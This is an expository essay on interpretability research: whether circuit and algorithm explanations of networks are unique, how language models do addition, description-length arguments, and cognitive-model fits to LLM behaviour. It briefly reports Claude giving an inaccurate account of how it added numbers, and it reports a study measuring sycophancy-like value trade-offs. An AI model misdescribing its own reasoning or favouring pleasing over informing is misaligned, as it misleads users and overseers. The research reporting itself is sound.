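We could count a unit as "on" when its activation is above 1. Unit 1 then represents "A is greater than B", unit 2 represents "B is greater than A", and the answer is 1 if either is on. Or we could count a unit as "on" when its activation is 1 or more. Unit 1 then represents "A is at least as large as B", unit 2 represents "B is at least as large as A", and the answer is 0 if both are on. Both algorithms fit every row of the table.

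An intervention could distinguish the greater-than algorithm from the at-least algorithm. If we copy unit 1's activation from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1), the two units' activations are 1 and 2. The greater-than algorithm then gives 1, and the at-least algorithm gives 0. The network's output depends on how its next layer uses the two units.

Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies, one without such interventions and one with them. In the first, they looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for every way of reading the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of about 45,500.

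The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as in the Alpaca study. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and tried every way of assigning their intermediate values to groups of units. Excluding assignments that another already covered, they found 159 with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 assignments involve only two algorithms, and for a psychologist it may not matter which units carry out a step. The 85 circuits passed only a weak test, because a circuit that can compute XOR on its own may not be the one the network relies on. These numbers therefore don't show that the network had thousands of equally good cognitive models. Some networks also run two procedures at once, in which case two explanations can both be right. Still, both algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly, so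 the test could not distinguish between them.

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These counts exclude networks for which the search found nothing, and the counts for the first strategy are too low because the program skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

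By contrast, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer possible explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity for each gate. The number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to four, and then did not change significantly.

Language models are far larger than these networks but also use the same units for a wide range of tasks, so it is unclear which effect matters more in them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to such models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why. Their largest test was a network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 perfect circuits. This suggests circuits are not unique in larger networks either, but the test did not compare algorithms.

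More thorough interventions can sometimes make the explanation identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which adding interventions on single components is enough. It also suggests that coarser descriptions could help by treating several circuits that do the same job as one variable.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to units directly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may translate the activations in any way they like, as long as the translation is reversible. The definition of causal abstraction allows this, although most studies use only rotations or similar linear maps. They proved that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets these conditions:

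- The possible inputs can form a list, even an infinite one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

A researcher might want to show that a network that does the price task perfectly uses the midpoint between the two limits. Every prompt produces its own pattern of activations, so the researcher can use the pattern to identify the prompt, calculate the midpoint by hand and call the result the value of the midpoint variable. When the test swaps midpoints, the researcher works out what the midpoint algorithm would answer and chooses a pattern that makes the network give that answer. The network passes every test, but the researcher's translation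 between activations and variables has calculated all the midpoints.

The theorem only shows that a suitable translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such translations. They returned to hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the match with the two-check algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, which were small neural networks, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% in the first layer.

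They found the same problem in Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and the algorithm's one intermediate variable was the order of the names. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes. With random weights, every model had an alignment score of 100%. The two smaller models had lower alignment scores after full training than before it, even though neither had learned the task.

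In practice, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object was hard to align. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps. Several other algorithms reached high scores, so Geiger, Harding and Icard seem to overstate the difficulty when they conclude from these experiments that suitable translations are strikingly hard to learn.

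### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers have had a similar debate about physical objects. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that if we define "running a program" loosely enough, nearly any object runs nearly any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. We can let one state stand for "write 5, carry 1", the next for "write 4" and the last for "write 12", and say that the rock has added 328 and 917. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar. We call these triviality arguments because, if every object runs every program, saying that a brain runs one is uninformative.

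David Chalmers answered in 1996 that such labels cover only a single run. To run a program, an object must also be able to go through the right states for other inputs. Each part of the program's state, such as the carry counter or the current column, must correspond to a part of the object, and these parts must affect each other as the program specifies. The rock does not meet this standard, because nothing about it would have changed if the sum had been 328 + 916.

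Causal abstraction is a more exact version of Chalmers's requirement, so it should have ruled out the triviality arguments. But Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because its translations give the right result under interventions. The theorem is narrower, though. It applies only to networks that already solve the task, which excludes a rock.

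Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that such a network implements every algorithm for its task. They think it is enough for implementation that, with the right translation, someone could control the network by changing the algorithm's variables one at a time. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. The question then becomes which of the many algorithms the network runs is worth knowing about, rather than whether it runs a particular one.

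### Ways to narrow the choice

The usual answer is to allow only linear maps. One reason is that each unit in a later layer starts by taking a weighted sum of earlier activations, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum makes available. When Sutter and colleagues followed a Pythia model through training, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while a flexible non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. They admit that this makes linear maps look right, but they could not formalize the intuition.

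Restricting the search to linear structure requires researchers to assume that the structure is linear, when they might have wanted to find out whether it is. The small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences are a known exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but most searches there have looked only for linear structure. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 assignments without any rotation.

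*Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose what each method assumes. One of its examples is activation patching, which assumes that copying activations does not switch on a parallel circuit that is normally inactive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes using identifiability theory to determine whether different methods, such as probes, sparse autoencoders and DAS, find equivalent features. Agreement between them would be reassuring, but methods that share an assumption could agree and still be wrong.

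Preferring the simplest explanation would exclude the translation with serial numbers, which is far more complicated than the midpoint algorithm it is supposed to reveal, but it gives little guidance in less extreme cases. The greater-than and at-least algorithms, for example, are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm, and in their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. A simple algorithm may also need a complicated map while a longer one needs only a rotation, and nobody has a principled way to trade one kind of simplicity against the other. Townsend made the same objection to psychologists who preferred one-by-one search because it seemed simpler. He argued that parsimony is hard to measure and tends to depend on the theorist's taste. Gradient descent also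 doesn't necessarily learn the procedure that people find simplest, as adding on five dials shows.

On a more relaxed view, several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute over whether DAS can mislead researchers by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Wu and colleagues answered in part that explanations found with DAS still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a model's price comparisons, but a psychologist would have to give up strong equivalence, the claim that the system goes through these steps and not others. Also, two explanations that make the same predictions for every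 intervention tried so far can differ on the next one.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead favour testing whether an algorithm helps predict what the system does in new situations. Suppose a child can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm, it should also work for up and down arrows, provided the child can tell them apart. If the child still fails with arrows, we should doubt that the original steps involved "sameness" in general.

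This test would catch some artificial translations. When Sutter and colleagues learned a non-linear map for the Pythia task with one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned facts about particular names. But the kind of new input matters, since the maps for random networks scored high on unseen examples of the same kind as the training examples.

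The best evidence that algorithms help with prediction comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict when a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters would answer correctly after a change in its inputs. Their most successful method works like this for the price task:

1. Use DAS on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores the algorithm's variables.
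2. Run the model on a new prompt, for example one with prices in lira, and copy the activations for one variable into runs on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model then gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. If it usually does, predict that its answer to the new prompt is correct.

Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They compared their method with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt.

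| Change in the inputs | Algorithm's variables | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names from another language, in sentences like the one about Mary and John | 0.997 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

This method was best on eight of the ten changes of this kind tested across five tasks. On average, it scored almost 14% higher than earlier methods. On unchanged price prompts, the probe scored 0.96 and this method scored 0.91, but the probe was much less successful when the currency changed.

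The method was less useful where researchers knew little about the algorithm. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects ranging from international law to abstract algebra, the method scored 0.79, while the model's confidence scored 0.81. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions have little in common beyond their format, so the proposed algorithm was very incomplete.

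Researchers can also use prediction to choose between explanations that do equally well under interventions. Some activations in early layers had a high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, probably because the model computes them either way. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two candidate locations for a variable have similar interchange intervention accuracy, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correct answers.

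However, they tested only one established algorithm for each task, so their results show that variables with a causal role predict better than other activations, but not that a different algorithm would have predicted worse. The test also requires researchers to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. If the model fails when prices are in lira, it may have a narrower algorithm than we thought, or it may be running the same algorithm on a badly encoded price.

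New inputs also cannot distinguish between weakly equivalent algorithms, such as the greater-than and at-least algorithms. For any two numbers, one is greater than the other exactly when they are not each at least as large as the other. The algorithms would therefore predict the same answer for 7 and 12, or for −3 and 0.5. Only evidence about the intermediate steps could favour one of them, and even perfect scores under intervention left two algorithms possible for the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained.

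## Whether a trained network has a short description

Anyone who looks for the algorithm a network runs assumes there is one short enough to write down. This could be wrong, because a network might answer well by using thousands of small regularities in its weights that follow no common pattern. An accurate description would then be nearly as long as the list of weights.

Addition is a good test case because people know several short algorithms for it and language models learn to add from ordinary text. Three studies give different accounts of how the models do it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers as positions on dials and add them by rotation. Anthropic's *Tracing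 the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model studied most closely | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Problems | Four operations, numbers up to 300 | Addition, numbers up to 99 | Addition, numbers up to 99 |
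| Main method | Switching off units | Replacing activations with fitted formulas | Attribution graphs, then changes to features |

### A collection of rules

The answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. One unit in Llama is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond when the first number is even, when the answer has a certain digit in the tens place, or when the two numbers are equal. 158 ends up with the highest score because many units each raise its score slightly, and no single unit determines the answer.

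Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. These parts accounted for 96% of its performance. In the 16 later layers, keeping the 200 most important units per layer (about 1.5%) was enough, for a total of 3,200 units for each operation. A program then compared the problems that activated each unit most with the problems that each candidate rule picks out. It counted a unit as following a rule if more than 60% of the problems overlapped, and it found a rule for 91% of the units.

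The threshold is rather loose, and the program could choose from many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so some matches may mean little. Switching units off gives better evidence. When the units for one rule were switched off, accuracy on the problems that rule applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In another model, Pythia, switching off 25 relevant units per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

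On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the problems it got right, but together those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support.

### Numbers on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how the model represents a number. They found that GPT-J's activations for a number a fit a formula with nine terms: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks. With one dial, the formula traces a helix, the shape of a spring, because the position goes round the dial as the number climbs. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every dial:

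| Marks on the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it exactly. The other dials help rule out nearby numbers such as 94 and 96, as in Nanda and colleagues' clock-arithmetic network.

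To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, changed the first number, and then put back the activations for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. When they put back only what the nine-term formula predicts, the score rose by 7.21, 86% as much. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both numbers to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the dial positions of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn these into an answer. About 1% of the model's units were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing these units' values with fitted waves kept roughly 75% of their performance.

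The evidence is weakest for the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the model's representations of the two numbers and of their sum, but could not isolate the step that computes the sum. They suspect the model uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network.

### Two routes, and a different explanation

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. On one route, features for "about 36" and "about 60" led to a feature for "the sum is about 92". On the other, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" led to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together, these give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

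The researchers then suppressed the "ends in 6" feature, and the model answered 98. The answer's rough size stayed the same, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. This fits the two-route account, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 would. Anthropic also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced that version of the question too and found the same two routes. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating what people write about it, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part could include a carrying step. But the interventions show that the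 answer depends on the two routes, neither of which Claude mentioned.

### One network at different grains

In all three accounts, the model computes several partial facts about the answer in parallel, and only their combination determines a single number. None of the accounts includes the right-to-left carrying that children learn.

The rules and the dials could also be two descriptions of the same units. Suppose a unit's total follows the wave for the two-mark dial, which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. If the unit turns negative totals into zero, it is active only for even numbers, and a program that looks for rules would label it "the first number is even". Similarly, "ends in 5" is one position on the ten-mark dial, and "about 92" is a stretch of the hundred-mark dial. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves of this kind, but think they are only part of the mechanism.

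The disagreement is about how regular the mechanism is. If the model uses dials, one formula covers every pair of numbers and any gaps are noise, whereas separate rules can each work for some numbers and fail for others. There is evidence for both. The dial formula also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out when fitting it, which we wouldn't expect from a set of unrelated rules. But GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently, with a sharp break at 100. It got 80.5% of additions with numbers up to 99 right, against 23% with numbers up to 300 in the other study, though that study also used barer prompts. Some features in Claude respond to sums that begin with certain digits, which a few waves don't describe well.

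The dials therefore seem to be a shorter, rougher description of the same mechanism, at least for two-digit sums in GPT-J. Separate rules may account for some of what the waves do not.

Later work on Llama 3.1 makes the compact description more plausible. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the model answers "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Its representations of the months form a circle, so it could have added on a dial with 12 marks, but it uses the same dials as for ordinary numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the full paper, traces the addition to 28 units, about 0.2% of one layer. These units form separate clusters for different dials, and the model uses them for numbers, days and months.

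This is far fewer than 3,200, but the larger figure covers 16 layers and includes the units that turn a sum into an answer. The evidence that the dials control the answer also has a weakness, because the researchers had to make the dials' signals many times stronger than they naturally are to change the month. Goodfire calls its account incomplete for this reason.

### Several procedures in one system

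Even a very small network may not have a single procedure. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained networks on the same clock arithmetic as Nanda and colleagues and found a second method, which they named the Pizza algorithm. The network averages the positions of the tips of the two clock hands instead of adding the hands' angles. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour dial, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 14, or 2 o'clock.

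The Pizza algorithm has trouble with sums such as 3 + 9, where the hands point in opposite directions, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. A network that uses this algorithm has to rely on other dials for such pairs. A network that adds angles doesn't have this problem. Small changes to the design or the random starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that adding by rotation may likewise be one of several methods in a language model. The dials had less influence on the answer in Llama than in their other two models.

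People also switch between ways of adding, as Brown and colleagues suspected of one of their students. In 1987, the psychologist Robert Siegler showed that averaging can easily hide this switching. Young children's average response times fitted a model in which they always count up from the larger number, so that 8 + 3 takes three counts. But the children's behaviour and reports indicated that they did this on only about a third of the trials. On the rest, they recalled the answer, counted from one, split the problem into easier ones or guessed.

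A mixture model can handle this. Suppose a child recalls the answer in 1 second on 60% of trials and counts up on the other 40%, taking 1 second plus 0.4 seconds per count.

| Sum | When recalling | When counting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 2 | 1 s | 1.8 s | 1.32 s |
| 8 + 5 | 1 s | 3 s | 1.8 s |

This child takes either 1 second or 3 to solve 8 + 5. A child who always counts, at 0.16 seconds per count, would have the same average times but would take about 1.8 seconds on this problem every time. A mixture model gives each strategy its own predictions and a weight, here 0.6 and 0.4, and researchers can fit the weights along with the model's other parameters.

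A model with five strategies has four free weights. If the weights can differ for each of the 100 sums of two one-digit numbers, it has 400 and can fit almost any pattern without explaining why the child chose a strategy. Siegler's later models limited the number of free weights by adding a rule that children favour strategies that have worked quickly and accurately for them on similar problems.

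Such a mixture would be the wrong model for the two routes in Claude, because both contribute to the same answer. Suppose the rough route gives equal probability to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the other gives equal probability to the ten positive numbers below 100 that end in 5. A system that picked one route at random would answer 95 only 10% of the time. If a network instead adds the routes' scores, their probabilities multiply, and only 95 is left.

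A collection of rules that act together can still grow too large to be useful. A table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 300 has 90,601 entries. A list of 3,200 units is much shorter, but nobody could work through it by hand. The few types of rule would fit on a page, but they can't predict any answers without details of which ranges, remainders and digit patterns the model uses, and how strongly each one counts.

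### The argument from counting

There is also a general reason to doubt that large networks have short descriptions. Lillicrap and Kording point out that the weights of a network trained to recognise objects contain knowledge about many kinds of object in many kinds of scene. There may be no way to compress this knowledge into something a person can understand.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, turns this kind of doubt into a theorem. He defines an algorithm as a finite diagram whose arrows are labelled with operations. A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing each arrow with a smaller program. By this definition, a neural network's full list of matrix operations could count as an algorithm, but Seiller thinks such a list is not informative enough. He therefore asks for a succinct algorithm, whose size grows more slowly than the program's,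 for example as the square root of the program's size.

Few programs can have a short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than programs. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, but only 2,047 possible descriptions of 10 bits or fewer. Even if each description picked out a different program, fewer than one program in 10²⁶ would have a description that short. This share tends to zero as programs get longer. Seiller concludes that we should not expect a typical setting of a large network's weights to have a succinct algorithm.

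The count assumes a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm into one program. Without that procedure, a diagram with a single arrow labelled "compute the answer" would be a short algorithm for every program, since the arrow could stand for the whole program. Similarly, a cognitive model with few steps is short only if the steps are simple or are operations we already know the system has.

A short description in bits may also be useless as an explanation. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A succinct algorithm, together with the fixed procedure, shows that a network has low complexity, but the reverse doesn't hold. One line of code generates the examples for clock arithmetic, so a page containing the training program and the random starting number would be enough to reproduce the trained network exactly, but it wouldn't describe the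 dials.

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) explains that no general method can calculate a network's complexity, because this would require deciding whether each shorter program produces the right output, fails or runs forever, which is impossible in general. A failed search for a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

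### Why trained networks might be exceptions

The counting argument covers all possible weights, but training doesn't choose among them at random. A network that only memorised its examples would fail on new ones, so one that succeeds on new ones must have learned some regularity, which can make its description shorter.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this idea more precise using prequential coding, a way of sending data. Suppose we send someone the answers to all 12,769 clock-arithmetic problems one at a time, and both of us keep training the same network on the answers sent so far. While the network does no better than chance among the 113 possible answers, each answer takes 6.8 bits to send. Once it predicts the answers correctly, each takes almost none. Nanda and colleagues' network needed no more than 30% of the problems to learn the task, so the total would be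 at most about 26,000 bits, compared with 87,000 for a full table. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that the extra bits sent because the network is still learning set an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights.

This supports the reply, but the theorem measures length relative to the networks the training procedure tends to produce. The description is therefore short for someone who already has that procedure, and it need not consist of steps a person could follow.

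*Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) directly estimates the complexity of image networks with up to 100 million weights, before and after training, and reports that training lowered the estimates. This is what we would expect if training adds regularity. But the untrained weights are random, and a network can be much more regular than random numbers and still need millions of numbers to describe it.

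The pressure towards simplicity also does not always favour a short algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a version of XOR with a third input that reveals the answer, because it is higher for one answer than for the other. If the difference is large, a small network learns to use this input and needs only two units. If the difference is small, the network ignores it and uses four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy each solution requires can explain which one the network learns. For example, to turn a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 1, a network has to multiply it by 100, which takes large weights. So a lookup table can require less energy than a one-line rule that gives the same answers.

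Training may even remove a clear algorithm from a network. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) describes texture-recognition networks whose initial weights carry out a known algorithm, and warns that ordinary training can move the weights to a solution with no clear relation to that algorithm. If so, good performance on new inputs does not guarantee a readable procedure, and researchers who want one may have to restrict training.

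### Length against accuracy

Whether a network has a short description also depends on how many mistakes the description may make. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, so the description "it adds correctly" is wrong about 1,950 of its answers. We could list these as exceptions, using 14 bits to identify each sum and 8 bits to give the model's answer. Suppose that "it adds correctly" takes 100 bits, and that 1,500 of the wrong answers follow a pattern that takes another 200 bits to state. A description with no mistakes then takes 43,000 bits without the pattern and 10,200 bits with it.

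| Description | Rules | Listed answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of every answer | None | 10,000 × 8 bits | 80,000 bits |
| It adds correctly, with exceptions | 100 bits | 1,950 × 22 bits | 43,000 bits |
| The same, with a rule for 1,500 errors | 300 bits | 450 × 22 bits | 10,200 bits |

The extra rule shortens the description because it saves far more bits than it takes to state. A 200-bit rule that covered only nine exceptions would make the description longer. The minimum description length principle is to choose the description with the smallest total length. It serves much the same purpose as the penalty for extra parameters when psychologists compare models.

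If we drop the list of exceptions, though, we can no longer use the principle to decide how long the description should be. One person may be satisfied with 100 bits that predict four answers out of five, while another needs to know when the model will fail. The same choice comes up inside the network, where a formula with nine terms recovers 86% of the effect of a number's activations. More terms would recover more, but eventually the formula would be no easier to understand than the activations.

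It also helps to separate a network's steps from its knowledge. A model that can name the capital of every US state has to store 50 pairs of names, and no algorithm will make that list much shorter. But the procedure "find the state, then look up its capital" is short. Psychologists likewise model how people search their memory without listing everything a person remembers. A language model could therefore have short procedures for many tasks even if a full description of it would be very long. Steps and knowledge are harder to separate in arithmetic, because a unit that favours answers between 150 and 180 is both a piece of stored knowledge and a step in the calculation.

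## Fitting cognitive models to the behaviour of language models

Researchers can study a language model the way psychologists study a person, by giving it a task, recording its choices and fitting a cognitive model to them using maximum likelihood or a related method. This requires no access to the weights or activations, which companies keep private for many leading models.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) sorts the available methods by Marr's levels. At the computational level, researchers compare a language model's answers with an ideal. For example, coherent probabilities satisfy P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If a language model gives rain a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both 0.4 and at least one of them 0.8, the total is −0.1 instead of 0. For GPT-4's judgments, the total differed systematically from zero, much as it does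 for people's.

At the algorithmic level, researchers look for signs of how a model represents things. When they asked language models to rate how similar two musical notes are, the ratings fell as the notes got further apart but rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do. Indirect questions can give different results from direct ones. GPT-4 advised against stereotyping when asked whether women are poor at management, but when asked to match names with words, it often put Julia with "home" and Ben with "office". The implementation level covers the probes and interventions that researchers use inside networks.

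### Errors that follow the probability of text

A simple cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. The obvious way to decode it is to move every letter back 13 places, which works equally well for any message. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would nevertheless decode likely sentences better than unlikely ones, because their main training task is to predict text. The argument uses Bayes' rule:

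P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly. It gives the coded message a probability of 0.9 given the correct sentence, and 0.1 given a similar but wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in text, their scores are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the wrong sentence gets the higher score. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the 0.1 would be zero, and the wrong sentence would score zero however common it was.

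GPT-4's results fitted the prediction, including on the counting task that Ku and colleagues describe.

| Task | Accuracy when the answer is likely text | Accuracy when it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list | 97% (answer 30) | 17% (answer 29) |

The models also did better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same difficulty. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

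McCoy and colleagues give an account at the computational level. It predicts which problems will be harder, not the steps that lead to an answer, and they don't claim that the models calculate the two factors in Bayes' rule. The account still counts against the simplest algorithm, because a system that only shifted letters would decode all sentences equally well. A system that shifted letters and then changed the result into something more plausible could produce the models' errors.

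McCoy, Yao and colleagues reported the same pattern in five models, including Claude 3 and Llama 3, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024). In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they then tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The model did much better on many tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

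OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it contained, which gave researchers something like a response time. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, the rarer task. Researchers could therefore use token counts to detect differences in difficulty even in newer models that no longer make mistakes on such tasks.

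Simple statistics also predict much of what models do with ordinary text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found that three simple heuristics, one of them based on word frequency, explain up to 98% of the variance in models' word-level behaviour. The small remainder could still include most of what a model does when it solves a problem.

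### Informing against pleasing

Researchers can also take a cognitive model that fits human behaviour and estimate its parameters for a language model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, using a model of polite speech from Erica Yoon and colleagues (2020). In a typical story, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker thinks it deserves one star out of five. The speaker could say it was "terrible" or, more kindly, "not amazing".

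The model gives each phrase u a utility that depends on the speaker's true opinion s:

U = ω_inf × log P(s | u) + ω_soc × E(stars | u) + ω_pre × log P(φ | u)

- The informational term is higher when a listener who hears the phrase is more likely to infer the speaker's true opinion.
- The social term is the number of stars the listener will expect after hearing the phrase.
- The presentational term concerns how the speaker wants to appear. The number φ is the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (caring only about kindness) to 1 (caring only about informing).

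The weights ω_inf, ω_soc and ω_pre add up to 1. The probability of choosing a phrase is proportional to exp(αU), where α determines how strongly utility affects the choice, as β does in the bandit model.

Suppose "terrible" makes the listener 80% sure of one star and 20% sure of two, for an average of 1.2. "Not amazing" gives probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% for one to four stars, for an average of 2.5. With only these two phrases, no presentational term and α = 4, the choices would be as follows.

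| Weights | Utility of "terrible" | Utility of "not amazing" | Chance of "not amazing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing 0.7, pleasing 0.3 | 0.20 | −0.38 | 9% |
| Informing 0.4, pleasing 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 71% |

Murthy and colleagues inferred the weights from language models' choices. They used 13 stories, with opinions from one to five stars and eight phrases to choose from. They also asked each model whether someone with a given opinion thought the cake was, for example, "good", so that the fit used that model's interpretation of the words.

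They tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning or a moderate amount. Without instructions about goals, φ was about 0.23 higher with a little reasoning than with none, and about 0.21 higher with a moderate amount. The models that reasoned thus chose phrases more like a speaker who wants to seem informative. However, the Google and OpenAI models that reasoned were different models from the ones that didn't, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

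Instructions had a clearer effect. Yoon and colleagues had asked people to be informative, kind or both, with these results:

| Goal given to people | φ | ω_pre |
|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The same goals moved the language models' φ much further. It rose sharply when the models were told to be informative and fell sharply when they were told to make someone feel good. The instruction to make someone feel good also produced a high ω_pre but low ω_inf and ω_soc. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a sign of sycophancy, in which a model gives a lot of weight to appearing kind but little to information or the listener's feelings. But these models had been told to make someone feel good, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect sycophancy that comes from training.

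They also tracked two smaller open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, as they were trained on preferences from people or other models. The estimates changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or training method, and Qwen consistently gave more weight to informing than Llama did.

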